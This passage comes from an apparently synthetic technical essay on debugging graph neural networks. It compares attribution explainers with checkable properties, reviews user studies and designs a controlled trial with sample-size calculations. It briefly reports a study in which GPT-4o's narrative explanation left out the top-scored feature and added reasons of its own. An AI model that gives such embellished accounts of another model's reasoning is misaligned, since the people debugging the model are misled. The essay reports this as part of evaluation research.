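The smallest repair is to edit the GNN so that it gets one input right while its other predictions stay the same. This requires only the correct label for that input and no explanation, so it is a useful baseline for repairs that start from an attribution or a property. Such an edit is difficult because a GNN applies the same functions to every node, and a change that corrects one node may affect many others.

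The link-counting model from the breadth-first search example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an engineer notices that it outputs "visited" for a node with three unvisited neighbours and corrects this error by raising the threshold from three links to four. The model now wrongly outputs "unvisited" for node 0, which also has three incoming links, and it still outputs "visited" for a node with four unvisited neighbours. The edit removed the error that the engineer saw but not its cause, which is that the model counts links.

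## What studies with people have measured

Tests with planted faults can show that an explanation contains the right information, but not that it helps an expert find the fault sooner, because that depends on how people work. Some researchers doubt that a single, fixed output of any kind helps much with debugging.

### The objection to one-off explanations

Khan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explainers 2.0*, use the label "GNN Explainers 1.0" for the explainers of the field's first five years, such as GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. They see six weaknesses in these tools:

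- They output scores instead of structures that users know from their own field.
- Their explanations can change drastically after a slight change to the graph.
- They usually optimise one measure, such as fidelity, which gives a biased picture of the model.
- They explain the final output once, without showing what happened in each layer.
- They mostly cover the classification of nodes and graphs and neglect other tasks.
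- Users cannot put questions to them, and seldom get an answer in ordinary language or by example.

The fourth weakness matters most for debugging. In a talk abstract also titled *GNN Explainers 2.0*, Khan wants data scientists to be able to trace how an input changes through the network and find where the error arises. One system that Khan and colleagues recommend, SliceGXQ, explains a GNN layer by layer.

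Khan and colleagues direct this criticism at explainers, but much of it also applies to checkable properties. GNN-Infer returns a fixed list of properties, and a user who finds one odd has to work out the next test alone. Khan and colleagues still expect rules, patterns and contrasting examples to take less mental effort than raw subgraphs.

Habibi and colleagues describe the missing functions in more detail. Users should be able to ask why the GNN made a prediction, why it did not make a different one, what a given change would do, how to get another prediction, and which similar inputs get the same prediction. They should also be able to compare explanations of positive and negative examples, and compare different GNNs on the same data. An attribution directly answers only the first of these questions. A property also identifies other inputs that get the same output, because its condition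 describes them.

To illustrate some of these requirements, Habibi and colleagues built two displays of GNNExplainer's output for a GNN that predicts economic hardship in Chicago neighbourhoods. One is a flat map that supports only "why" questions. The other is a virtual-reality graph that users can rotate, and it also supports "why not", "what if" and "what else" questions. The researchers left the evaluation of both to future work.

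There is little evidence from users for the programme as a whole. Khan and colleagues write that it is still an open question what makes an explanation acceptable to users and how explanations affect what users do. They take their criteria for a good explanation from human-computer interaction, cognitive science and social psychology, not from experiments in which people debugged GNNs. In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) cite a study in which interactive explanations improved comprehension more than static ones but slowed decisions.

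The objection nevertheless sets the right standard, which is whether people debug better with an explanation than without it.

### Ratings from users

Researchers can assess an explanation's *rated* usefulness by asking participants how clear or helpful it was. To assess its *measured* usefulness, they can set a task with a known answer and compare how well people do with and without the explanation.

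How highly people rate an explanation can differ a lot from how well it helps them find faults. Suppose an explanation of the fake-account detector lists several plausible reasons why an account looks real but leaves out the suspicious page. Readers may find it clear and convincing, yet they will be less likely to discover the backdoor. Most of the GNN studies discussed here collected only ratings.

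Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *GNNLens*, interviewed 12 people who had designed or applied GNNs and were not co-authors. GNNLens displays a GNN's predictions next to those of two other models, one that uses only the node features and one that uses only the links. If the features-only model makes the same mistake as the GNN, the features are a likely cause. The researchers demonstrated a complete analysis, then asked the participants to follow the same steps to find the causes of prediction errors.

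On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave GNNLens 4.50 for helping them understand the data and predictions overall, 4.25 for identifying patterns in the errors, and 3.92 for analysing the causes. The differences are small for a group of 12, but the lowest score is for the step that debugging depends on most. Jin and colleagues had no comparison group and did not report how many causes the experts found or whether those causes were correct.

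The paper's two case studies are more informative about debugging, although both analysts were co-authors. One analyst examined a GNN trained on the citation dataset Cora-ML. The GNN had classified a paper labelled "Neural Networks" as "Probabilistic Methods". The analyst saw that the paper contained the words "markov", "model" and "chain", read it, and concluded that the label was wrong. Three neighbouring papers had the same problem. The analyst had found a real fault in the data and confirmed it independently of the GNN.

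The other analyst investigated why a GNN misclassified so many products of one class in a network of Amazon purchases. The analyst considered the class's small number of training examples as a cause, but another class also had few and did well. A better clue was that for 264 of the 331 products in the weak class, the nearest training examples mostly belonged to other classes. The analyst proposed giving the weak class more weight in training, but the paper does not report testing this.

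Both analysts worked from predictions, labels, features and neighbours. Neither used an attribution, although GNNLens can display GNNExplainer's output. A well-organised view of the data and predictions is therefore a serious alternative to both attributions and properties.

Wang and colleagues designed the tool DrugExplorer for experts in drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. These experts have to decide which of a GNN's suggestions are worth costly laboratory tests. An early prototype for COVID-19 used GNNExplainer. DrugExplorer instead explains a prediction with paths, such as one from a drug through a protein to a disease, and can group paths of the same type.

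Wang and colleagues evaluated DrugExplorer in a user study and expert interviews. According to Habibi and colleagues, the participants wanted more specific detail and did not find the abstractions useful or close to how they normally reason. This counts against the view that people prefer higher-level patterns. The reason may be that a drug expert judges one suggestion at a time and needs to know which protein is involved, while an engineer looking for a recurring fault needs the pattern.

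In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) tried to make attributions easier to read by having the language model GPT-4o turn GNNExplainer's output into a short narrative. Twenty machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated GNNExplainer's output alone, the narrative alone, and both together by scoring their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for six of those statements.

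| Statement | GNNExplainer | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| It gave me insight into the factors behind the prediction | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| I feel confident in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| It is convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| It is suitable for communicating predictions to others | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

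The combination scored significantly higher than GNNExplainer alone on all eight statements. The narrative alone scored significantly higher on only four: understandability, satisfaction, convincingness and suitability for communication. Insight, probably the statement closest to debugging, had the smallest gain in both comparisons.

Greater trust and confidence are good only if the prediction is right. If a narrative makes every prediction more convincing, it makes errors harder to notice. One of the two GNNs in the study predicted whether basketball players earn more than the median salary, with an AUC of 0.80, so some of its predictions were wrong. The questionnaire did not test whether participants could tell these from the correct ones.

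One of the published examples shows how this could happen. The GNN predicted a high salary for a player, and GNNExplainer gave its highest feature score, 0.615, to the position "power forward-center". The narrative omits this position and describes the player as a small forward, the feature with the second-highest score. It adds that small forwards are versatile and often earn more, and suggests that the player's average height may help with adaptability. These reasons come from the language model's general knowledge, not from the GNN. Someone debugging the GNN would want to know why a position that the player apparently does not hold had the highest score, but someone who read only the narrative would not know that it did.

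In the smaller user study in *Coca*, the work on explaining vulnerability detectors, three master's students and two security experts each judged explanations of ten different vulnerable functions. In 86% of cases they agreed at least somewhat that the explanation contained enough information to understand the vulnerability, and in 94% that it was concise enough.

The participants also saw a description of each vulnerability and the annotated lines, so they could understand the vulnerability without the explanation. In the same paper's test data, explanations for the detector used in the user study covered on average only about 48% of the annotated lines. An expert may not need every line, but the ratings could also have been high because the annotations supplied what the explanations missed. Only one person rated each function, so the study can't show whether different people would have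 agreed.

Ratings of scientific quality may not show whether an explanation is true of the model. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) presents REx, which explains a suggested drug by its connections to the disease in a medical knowledge graph. Two life-science graduates rated ten of its explanations alongside those of a rival method, MINERVA, consulting outside references where necessary. The ratings favoured REx in all ten cases. But a connection can be scientifically valid even if the model did not use it, so ratings like these mainly assess the biology. An explanation that is true of the model would be more useful for debugging, even if it were scientifically absurd.

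### A measured gain in judging predictions

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) measured participants' performance as well as their opinions. Its GNN, TxGNN, predicts which drugs could treat a disease, including diseases that have no treatment yet. TxGNN's explainer scores every link in a medical knowledge graph from 0 to 1 and shows the important ones as paths from the drug to the disease, so its explanations are attributions. In a fidelity test, keeping only the roughly 15% of links that scored above 0.5 lowered TxGNN's performance slightly, from 0.890 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Keeping only the other links lowered it to 0.628.

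Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. Explanations increased their accuracy by 46%, their confidence by 49%, and the time they took to decide. The gain in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0443, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

This is the best evidence among these studies that an attribution can improve what people do with a GNN's output. However, the gain may not mean that participants became better at spotting errors. Three quarters of the 16 predictions were correct, so a person who accepted them all would have been right 75% of the time. Participants without explanations did worse than that. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, theirs must have been 68% or less if the 46% rise is relative, or 54% or less if it is in percentage points.

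Without explanations, then, the participants must have rejected some correct predictions. Explanations could have raised their accuracy just by making them more willing to accept TxGNN's predictions. For example, a hypothetical participant who accepts half of the 12 correct predictions and rejects half of the 4 wrong ones is right 8 times out of 16. If explanations persuade this participant to accept everything, the number of right answers rises by 50%, to 12, but the participant no longer catches any errors.

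The actual result and the rise in confidence fit this pattern as well as they fit a real improvement in judgement. Separate figures for correct and wrong predictions would distinguish the two. Accepting more good suggestions helps a doctor looking for treatments, but for debugging the four wrong predictions matter most. Even a participant who rejected all four would only have noticed errors, because the task did not include finding out why TxGNN made them or correcting the model.

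### Finding planted bugs in an image classifier

A study of image classifiers comes closer to debugging, though it is only indirect evidence about GNNs. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise ten species of bird and planted several faults in it by choosing its training images. For example, every training image of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other training image did, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. The training images of pine grosbeaks showed mostly the red males, and the model failed on the yellow females.

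Some of these faults caused visible errors. Others were shortcuts that also worked on the test images, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them. Eighteen machine-learning practitioners had an hour each to decide whether the model was ready for use and, if not, what to fix. They thought aloud while using an interface that offered several kinds of explanation. Participants got one point for finding a fault and proposing a sensible correction, and half a point for describing the fault without a sensible correction.

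In a study by Balayn and colleagues, participants found an average of 3.5 faults with corrections, and experienced participants found up to seven. About two thirds of the participants succeeded by the researchers' standard. The plots leave out three participants who had a lot of experience in computer vision. These three found fewer than two faults each and did not want to look for faults in the features that the model used. It is unclear whether the average includes them.

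These results show that people can use such an interface to find a model's faults, but not that the explanations were responsible, because no group worked without them. The interface also displayed the model's accuracy for each species and a table of which species it confused, and participants concentrated on the faults visible there. The researchers compare this with earlier interviews in which practitioners had few or no explanations and mostly did not test their theories. But those interviews involved a different, hypothetical model, so they cannot serve as a control.

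Participants did not think of the shortcuts that still gave correct answers unless the researchers prompted them, though some came across one by chance while investigating a visible error. This agrees with the doubts about unexpected shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. It also means that part of the score came from faults the participants would have missed working alone.

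The interface offered both local explanations, which highlight the important parts of one image, and global ones, which give how often the model relies on a feature such as "cactus" or "red". A local explanation is an attribution. A global one resembles a likely property, because it is a general claim with figures for how common the feature is and how often the model is right when it uses it. But it is looser than a property, because a reader told that "the model looked at a cactus in 80% of the images it called Gila woodpecker" still doesn't know how often an image with a cactus gets that label.

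Participants typically used global explanations to find irrelevant features that the model relied on often, while rare errors were easier to understand from individual images. In one case, the global explanations showed that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks. The local explanation showed that the model had mistaken one American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak because the brightness of the photo made part of the bird look red. The global explanations alone could not have revealed this because they did not describe brightness.

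Both kinds of explanation also led people to wrong conclusions. Some participants assumed that any feature the model highlighted in a correctly classified image must be relevant, so they blamed the different features highlighted in misclassified images. Others formed a theory from very few images, did not check it further, and proposed the wrong correction. One participant decided early on that the model depended too much on colour in general, found images that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for other faults. Global explanations misled people who concentrated on an interesting feature that occurred in hardly any images.

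The results for local explanations are probably too optimistic for GNNs. Anyone can see that a highlighted cactus is not part of a bird, but a highlighted subgraph is harder to read, and only a specialist can say whether a group of atoms or accounts should matter. The participants were not bird experts, but the interface showed them encyclopaedia information about the features to expect in each species, which acted as a rough specification. People who debug a GNN for fraud detection have no such reference.

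The errors are more likely to carry over. People can generalise from too few cases with any type of data, and a GNNExplainer user who studies three misclassified accounts could do so just as easily. In the bird study, only two participants, both experienced, could suggest a plausible cause for the one lesser goldfinch that the model had called a hairy woodpecker. The others complained that they had no similar failures to compare it with. Single GNN errors may be hard to diagnose for the same reason, since an attribution for one error doesn't give the user similar failures to compare.

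### Reading dozens of properties

None of the GNN studies above asked people to judge checkable properties. Experts did confirm a property of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, but this did not test whether they would have recognised a property that described a fault. The closest substitute is therefore the global explanations in the bird study. These were easier to read than most properties because they used words such as "cactus" and "red", while a property of a GNN may be a set of inequalities between features. Even so, all but one of the participants preferred pictures to text.

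The task gets harder when there is more to review. GNN-Infer produced 89 approximate properties for depth-first search. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about an hour and a half, and participants in the bird study had only an hour. Cedro and Martens limited their explanations to seven features and seven nodes because of a well-known theory about how much information people can hold in mind.

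False alarms would also add up. Suppose a tool returns 40 properties, one of which describes a fault, and an expert judges each property correctly 80% of the time. The expert would have an 80% chance of recognising the faulty property but would also flag about eight of the 39 harmless ones (0.2 × 39 = 7.8), so about one flag in eleven would mark a real fault. If the expert were right 95% of the time, the share would rise to about one in three. These accuracy figures are invented, and the studies above did not measure how accurately experts judge GNN properties.

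Readers would probably sort the list and read from the top, since participants in the bird study could rank and filter the global explanations. The order would then determine which faults they find. Listing the properties that cover the most inputs first would protect readers from the rare features that misled people in that study, but it would also push a backdoor to the bottom, because the condition that triggers a backdoor is rare by design.

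If the data have reliable labels, a computer can put the properties in a better order. It can collect the inputs that meet each property's condition, count how often the GNN's output is wrong on them, and list the worst properties first. For example, the link-counting model's property about nodes with three incoming links would move up the list because some of the outputs it covers are wrong. The expert would then read a few properties that already have evidence of a fault.

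This ordering does not work if the labels hide the fault. A shortcut that gives the right answer on all the available data produces no errors to count, and neither does a backdoor if the attacker also changed the labels. A person then has to see from the condition alone that something is wrong, as when a fake-account detector relies on one obscure page. Participants in the bird study mostly overlooked such faults until somebody pointed them out.

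Attributions can also be too numerous to read, since a GNN with 500 wrong predictions has 500 attributions. Participants in the bird study said that global explanations are most useful when many images fail in a similar way, because nobody can look at every image. Many combined the two kinds of explanation. Those who started from individual images checked their theory on more images or against the global explanations. Those who started from a global explanation looked at a few images to see whether it held. A tool for GNNs could support the same habit by showing, next to each property, a few inputs that meet its condition and the attribution for each.

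## How to test which explanation helps experts more

No study has yet given both attributions and checkable properties to people debugging the same faulty GNNs and compared how much each helped. Explanations of any kind are rarely tested with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 128 (0.7%) of the 18,254 papers searched included some form of human evaluation.

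### Levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three levels of evaluation for explanations. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. In a human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified version of that task. A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed score, such as fidelity, instead of people.

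Testing whether an explanation helps an expert debug a GNN belongs to the first level of evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow experts to do a simpler or partial version of the task, which shortens the experiment and makes it easier to find volunteers. The trial below does this by giving engineers who build GNNs half an hour for each of several small models. The participants have to be engineers because the task includes repairing the model. A trial with chemists or fraud investigators would need a different task, such as judging whether the model's behaviour makes sense.

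Small differences between a test and real work can change the result. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), explanations appeared to improve the accuracy of professional fraud analysts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the same analysts and found no evidence that the explanations helped. The first study had adjusted the data so that half the transactions were fraudulent. The second kept the true rate of 15%, let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, and weighted each mistake by its cost to the merchant. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear which change made the difference.

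### Five conditions

Each participant works in one of five conditions:

- ordinary tools only;
- ordinary tools and attributions;
- ordinary tools and properties;
- ordinary tools, attributions and properties;
- ordinary tools and sham attributions, which look real but do not come from the model.

The ordinary tools are the trained GNN, its code and data, its predictions, a table of its errors by class, and a way to edit a graph and rerun the GNN. The predictions must be included, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the explanations contribute. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study with this problem. Five anaesthetists did better with a model and its explanations than with neither, but no group had the model alone.

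The organisers compute the attributions and properties in advance, because inferring properties can take hours, and report the computing time separately. All conditions use the same drawing of each graph, which avoids the differences between drawings that Habibi and colleagues describe.

Everyone also practises for the same length of time on models with known faults. Practice reduces the risk that the trial measures familiarity with the tools. In the bird study by Balayn and colleagues, participants without computer vision experience who found at most one fault did not know where to start. The organisers group people by experience, then randomly assign the members of each group to conditions.

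#### The same specification for everyone

Properties are easier to judge with a specification. But if only the participants who see properties receive a specification, they might do better because of the specification alone. For example, anyone who knows that visited nodes should stay visited can test this directly.

Every participant gets the same specification, in plain words and as code that tests it. It includes plain words because logical formulas would be easier to compare with properties than with attributions. For tasks that nobody can specify in full, a domain expert writes a page on what should and should not influence the prediction. Balayn and colleagues gave their participants a similar page for each bird species.

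This makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to people who have a specification. To find out whether properties help people without one, the organisers would have to repeat the trial with the specification removed from every condition.

#### A sham attribution

Having any explanation at all may make people work more carefully or just feel more confident. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations raise user satisfaction whether or not they are correct. Two surveys, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) and *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), describe random or uninformative explanations as a baseline that can control for this effect. The effect may depend on where people think the explanation came from. *Beyond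 Satisfaction* (2025) cites a study in which empty explanations increased trust when participants thought they came from a human, but not from a machine.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, show how to build such a control for written explanations. They asked language models to judge how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was. For each judgment, the model received a text explaining that forecast, a text written for a different forecast, or no text. To create the mismatched pairs, they shuffled the texts so that none stayed with its own forecast.

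| Text shown | Correct judgments | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither text improved accuracy significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence rose because a text was present, whatever its content. The evidence for this is weak, since the rise with the wrong text just missed significance (p = 0.051), and failing to find a difference between the two texts does not prove that they work equally well. Still, they needed the wrong text to test whether content mattered.

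The organisers create a sham attribution by drawing a random connected subgraph around the explained node, with as many links as the real attribution, and giving it the same scores in random order. They don't shuffle attributions between predictions because the nodes marked for one prediction may not exist in the neighbourhood of another. For node 0 in the breadth-first search example, the real attribution marks the link from node 1. The sham marks the link from node 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, so it has a one in three chance of being right. The organisers keep the shams that happen to be right, because shams that were always wrong would steer people away from the cause and make real attributions look better than they are.

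The sham helps to interpret the other results. Suppose participants with ordinary tools name the cause for 40% of the faulty models, and those with real attributions for 60%. If participants with the sham also reach 60%, people probably benefited from having somewhere to start, and any marked subgraph would have helped as much. If they reach only 40%, the real attributions contained useful information.

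All participants hear in advance that some explanations in the trial may be wrong, because warning only the sham group would reveal the sham. Afterwards, they learn which condition they were in. A list of properties inferred from a different model could serve as a sham for properties, but testing it would require a sixth group. Without that group, part of any gain from properties over ordinary tools could come from having something extra to read.

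#### Coding assistants

Many engineers debug with a coding assistant, a language model that can write and run code. We learn little about how these engineers work from a trial that bans assistants. But if a trial sets no limits on their use, an assistant could write an explainer for a participant who is supposed to have only ordinary tools.

The trial therefore gives every participant the same version of one assistant, with the same usage limit. The assistant can access the same files as the participant. In conditions without attributions or properties, the organisers block the software packages that produce them, and they log all sessions to see whether anyone rebuilt an explainer. Participants may still test the GNN on an edited graph, because that is an ordinary check.

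Before the trial, the organisers let the assistant work alone on each faulty model with ordinary tools. If the assistant reliably finds the cause of a fault, nearly everyone will succeed in every condition, so the organisers cannot use that fault to tell which explanation helps more.

### Choosing and checking the faults

A third party with no stake in either kind of explanation chooses the faults, because developers know which faults their own tool reveals well and could favor them. The third party chooses before anyone runs an explainer or a property-inference tool on the models, and keeps in the test any faults that neither tool reveals, since practitioners will encounter those too.

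Half of the faults, such as a wrong feature value, change the prediction for a single input. The other half, such as a forgotten self-link, a shortcut or a backdoor, affect a whole class of inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people may need explanations of individual decisions to justify those decisions, and general patterns to detect bias. Attributions might therefore help more with faults that affect a single input, and properties with faults that affect a whole class.

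The mix of faults can determine which kind of explanation does better on average. Suppose properties raise the success rate by 20 percentage points on faults that affect a class and lower it by 20 points on faults that affect one input. If the two kinds of fault are equally common, the average difference is zero. If four out of five faults affect a class, properties appear to be 12 points better. The organisers should therefore report results for each kind of fault as well as the overall result.

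A GNN may not learn a planted fault, so the third party builds a second version of each model without the fault and runs three checks. First, the two versions must behave differently on the inputs the fault should affect, and the difference must be larger than that between two healthy GNNs trained from different random seeds. Second, undoing the fault must remove the difference. Third, routine retraining on the same data must not remove it, or participants could repair the model without diagnosing the fault.

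The trial also includes models without a planted fault. Otherwise, participants could assume that something is always wrong, and an explanation that makes every model look suspicious would seem helpful. A trained GNN may still have a natural fault that nobody knows about. If a participant reports one, the third party tests the claim without knowing the participant's condition, and counts it as a false alarm only if it is wrong.

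### Who sees which fault

The trial uses 20 faults. Each participant gets six models and spends up to 30 minutes on each. Four of the models contain different planted faults and two contain none. Participants know that some models may have no faults, but not how many.

The organisers divide the 20 faults into five sets of four. In each condition, they give one set to each of five participants, then reshuffle the faults into new sets for the next five. Each fault therefore comes up equally often in every condition, so no condition gets an easier selection, and no participant sees the same fault twice. The organisers also vary the order of the models, because people may improve with practice or get tired.

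The trial keeps each participant in one condition instead of switching conditions from one model to the next. If participants switched, they would have to learn every tool, and someone who had worked with properties might start to write similar tests in the condition with ordinary tools. Anyone who recognized a sham attribution might also distrust the real ones that followed. The trial needs more participants as a result, because switching would remove much of the variation between people, which Teufel and colleagues name as one reason such studies need large samples.

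### What to measure

The main outcome is whether the participant names the cause correctly. Participants write down what is wrong, which inputs it affects and where it comes from. Two graders compare each answer with a description of the fault that the third party wrote in advance. The graders do not know which condition each participant was in, and an assistant first removes phrases that would reveal it, such as "the property states". A correct answer must give the cause, such as "the code doesn't add self-links", and not just a symptom, such as "the model wrongly outputs 'unvisited' for some visited nodes".

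Balayn and colleagues combined diagnosis and correction in a single score. Such a score does not show whether an explanation helped with diagnosis or correction, so the trial scores them separately.

The second outcome is the time to a correct diagnosis. Some participants will run out of time, so we will know only that they needed more than 30 minutes. Statisticians call such times *censored*. Suppose three of five people find the cause of a fault after 10, 15 and 20 minutes, and the other two do not finish. Averaging only the three successes gives 15 minutes, which makes the task look easier than it was. Counting the other two as 30 minutes raises the average to 21, which is still too low. The median is 20 minutes however long the other two would have taken. Methods for survival data handle censored times in larger samples. A participant who gives a wrong answer after eight minutes counts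 as not having found the cause within the 30 minutes, because otherwise quick mistakes would look like fast diagnoses.

For the repair, participants submit a changed model, dataset or program, and everyone has the same computing power for retraining. The organisers test each submission on new inputs that the original fault affects and on ordinary inputs. A repair succeeds if it removes most of the errors on the affected inputs and lowers accuracy on the ordinary ones by no more than one percentage point. Raising the link-counting model's threshold, for example, would fail this test.

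The false alarm rate is the share of sound models in which a participant reports a fault. The trial has a larger share of faulty models than most workplaces, so readers need this rate separately to work out how many fault reports would be right in their own work. Suppose participants report a fault in 70% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. If half of all models are faulty, 70% of the reports are right, but if only one model in ten is faulty, about 21% are right.

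Finally, participants state the probability that their diagnosis is correct. The organisers can score this by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct diagnosis, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. A participant with a wrong diagnosis scores 0.81 if they were 90% sure and 0.36 if they were 60% sure. The organisers should also report average confidence separately for correct and wrong diagnoses. In the main forecasting experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, average confidence among wrong judgments rose from 3.46 with basic information to 3.90 with attributions, performance figures and an explanatory text. A tool that makes people more confident in wrong diagnoses may delay the repair even if it doesn't change how often they are right.

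The organisers publish these outcomes and the planned analysis before the trial starts, so they cannot choose the most flattering measure afterwards. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends this, along with a pilot study. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) calls for standard reporting guidelines and validated questionnaires so that researchers can compare studies. The organisers can also collect ratings of clarity or usefulness, but they do not use them to decide which explanation helps more.

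### How many people

The number of participants depends on how large a difference the trial should be able to detect. Suppose people name the cause correctly 40% of the time with attributions and 65% of the time with properties. The organisers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the *power* of the trial), with a 5% risk of reporting a difference if there is none. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a formula for comparing two proportions. For groups of equal size, the number of diagnoses needed per condition is

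$$n = \frac{\Big[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.40$, $p_2 = 0.65$ and $\bar p = 0.525$ is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The top of the fraction comes to about 3.84 and the bottom is 0.0625, so $n$ is about 62.

This assumes that all diagnoses are independent. Four diagnoses by one person are not, because a skilled engineer tends to do well on all of them. The usual correction multiplies $n$ by a *design effect*:

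$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

Here $b$ is the number of diagnoses per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between diagnoses by the same person. With $b=4$ and $\rho=0.2$, the design effect is 1.6, so the trial needs about 99 diagnoses per condition, or 25 people. *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* follows the same two steps.

The correlation is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations of this type between 0 and 0.20, but that range is for groups of students, and one person's diagnoses may well be more alike than the results of different students in a seminar. With a correlation of 0.4, the trial would need 35 people per condition.

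With 25 people in each of five conditions, the study needs 125 participants, who spend up to 375 hours in total on the models, not counting practice. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more people. To distinguish 40% from 50%, each condition would need about 388 independent diagnoses, which takes about 155 people if the correlation is still 0.2.

If participants switched conditions and diagnosed one faulty model in each, the correlation would reduce the number of participants needed, because each person would serve as their own comparison. About 50 participants in total would be enough (62 × (1 − 0.2)). This assumes that working in one condition does not affect performance in the next, which is doubtful for the reasons given above. But where experts are scarce, switching between the real conditions and giving the sham to a separate group may be the only feasible option.

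The organisers should also decide in advance that the main comparison is attributions against properties. Comparing every pair of conditions would mean ten tests, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. For the other comparisons they can use the Holm correction, as Lukassen and colleagues do. With four further comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails.

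### Why more people cannot replace more faults

Readers want to know how much an explanation helps with faults in general, but the calculation so far covers only the faults in the trial. The benefit varies from fault to fault, so a trial with one backdoor and a thousand engineers would measure very precisely how well people find that backdoor but provide little evidence about shortcuts or coding errors.

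Suppose properties raise the success rate by 25 percentage points on average over all faults, but the benefit varies between faults with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the trial uses four faults, their average benefit will typically differ from the true average by 25/√4 = 12.5 points. Even with unlimited participants, so that each fault's benefit is measured exactly, a standard test on the four benefits detects the average benefit only about 29% of the time. With ten faults, the chance rises to about 80%. Real trials have limited participants, so they need more than ten faults. With 20 faults, the variation between faults raises the number of people needed per condition from 25 to roughly 40.

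A mixed-effects model accounts for both kinds of variation. It treats the participants and the faults as samples from larger populations. For participant $i$ and fault $f$ in condition $c$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_c + u_i + v_f + w_{fc}$$

The term $\beta_c$ measures how well people do overall in condition $c$, $u_i$ is the participant's skill, and $v_f$ is how easy the fault is. The term $w_{fc}$ allows each condition to work better on some faults than on others. Without it, a tool that happens to suit most of the chosen faults can look better overall. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* makes the same point about research on reasoning, where scientists want conclusions about all logical puzzles of a certain type, not only the ones they used.

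Some researchers instead run one analysis that averages over the test items and another that averages over people. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this is better than ignoring the items but still produces too many false positives.

The statistical model cannot make up for a poor sample of faults. Four faults are too few to estimate reliably how much the benefit varies between faults. If the third party chose only faults in small citation networks, the results may not carry over to fraud detection.

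For designs like this, Stevenson recommends simulation instead of a formula. The organisers assume values for the benefit and for the variation between people and faults, generate artificial results, and analyse them as they plan to analyse the real ones. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and count how often they detect the benefit. If they detect it in fewer than 80% of runs, they add faults or people.

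Experiments in other fields are much larger. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 stimuli. At half an hour per diagnosis, that would be 800 hours of expert work in each condition. Differences in reaction time are much smaller than the differences in success rate assumed here, so a debugging trial can use fewer observations, but only if the benefit is large.

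A trial of this size that finds no difference will not prove that the two kinds of explanation are equally good. To claim that they are, the organisers have to state in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, and then show that the true difference very probably lies within it. Lukassen and colleagues used a range of about five percentage points either way and required a 95% probability that the difference lay inside it. In one of their comparisons, the probability was 34.8%, so the result was inconclusive.

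### Cheaper designs

Few research groups can recruit 125 GNN engineers. Other designs answer part of the question at lower cost.

| Design | Who takes part | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Lay people or engineers | Whether people understand an explanation | Whether they can find the cause of a fault |
| Simulated users | Nobody | Whether an explanation contains the necessary information | Whether people would notice and use it |
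| Expert case studies | A few experts | How experts use explanations and where they go wrong | Whether they would do as well without them |

#### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest both for human-grounded evaluation. The tasks are quick, and the organisers can get the right answers by running the model.

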